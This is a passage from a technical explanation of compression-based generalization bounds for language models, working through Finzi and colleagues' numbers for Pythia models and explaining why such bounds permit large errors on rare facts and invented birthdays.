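Finzi and colleagues take a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per parameter, so that C is about 1/9. They measure loss in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The first term is then 1.22 nats, the variation adds 0.03, smoothing 0.47 and rounding 0.10, about 1.8 in total. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on the expected loss is 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. The bound is not vacuous, but it allows the loss on redrawn tokens to be almost twice the training loss. For the Pythia family of models, evaluated at 4 bits per parameter,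 the variation and the rounding gap shrank as the models grew, while the two larger terms stayed the same.

At 3 bits per parameter, the model's description takes 0.15 bits per training token, regardless of how many different rare inputs the text contains.

The tail affects how much the model has to learn as the data grow. Finzi and colleagues also estimate the model's information content from its excess loss summed over the training run, much as Yang, Shi and colleagues did for image classifiers. If the excess loss falls like n^(−s), this total grows like n^(1−s), so C falls like n^(−s). With the memorizer's s, the total grows like n^(1/γ), the same rate as the redundancy of a power-law envelope, so a heavier tail makes this version of the bound improve more slowly. For the Pythia models, the total grew roughly like the square root of the data, and the bounds were weaker than those from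 counting parameters. Finzi and colleagues expect the bounds from summed loss to become the stronger ones at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

Because the bound limits only the average loss over all tokens, it allows large errors on rare ones. With the smoothing in the example above, the loss on any token is at most about 13 nats. If one token in a thousand completes a rare fact, failing completely on all of these tokens would add at most about 0.013 nats to the average. The slack of 1.8 nats is more than a hundred times larger, enough to allow a model to do no better than random guessing on one token in six.

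The bound also covers only new continuations of contexts from the training data, so it doesn't apply to a question about a person who appears nowhere in that data. A calibrated base model can have a small generalization gap and still invent birthdays at the singleton rate, because spreading probability over plausible dates minimizes log loss when the date is unknown.
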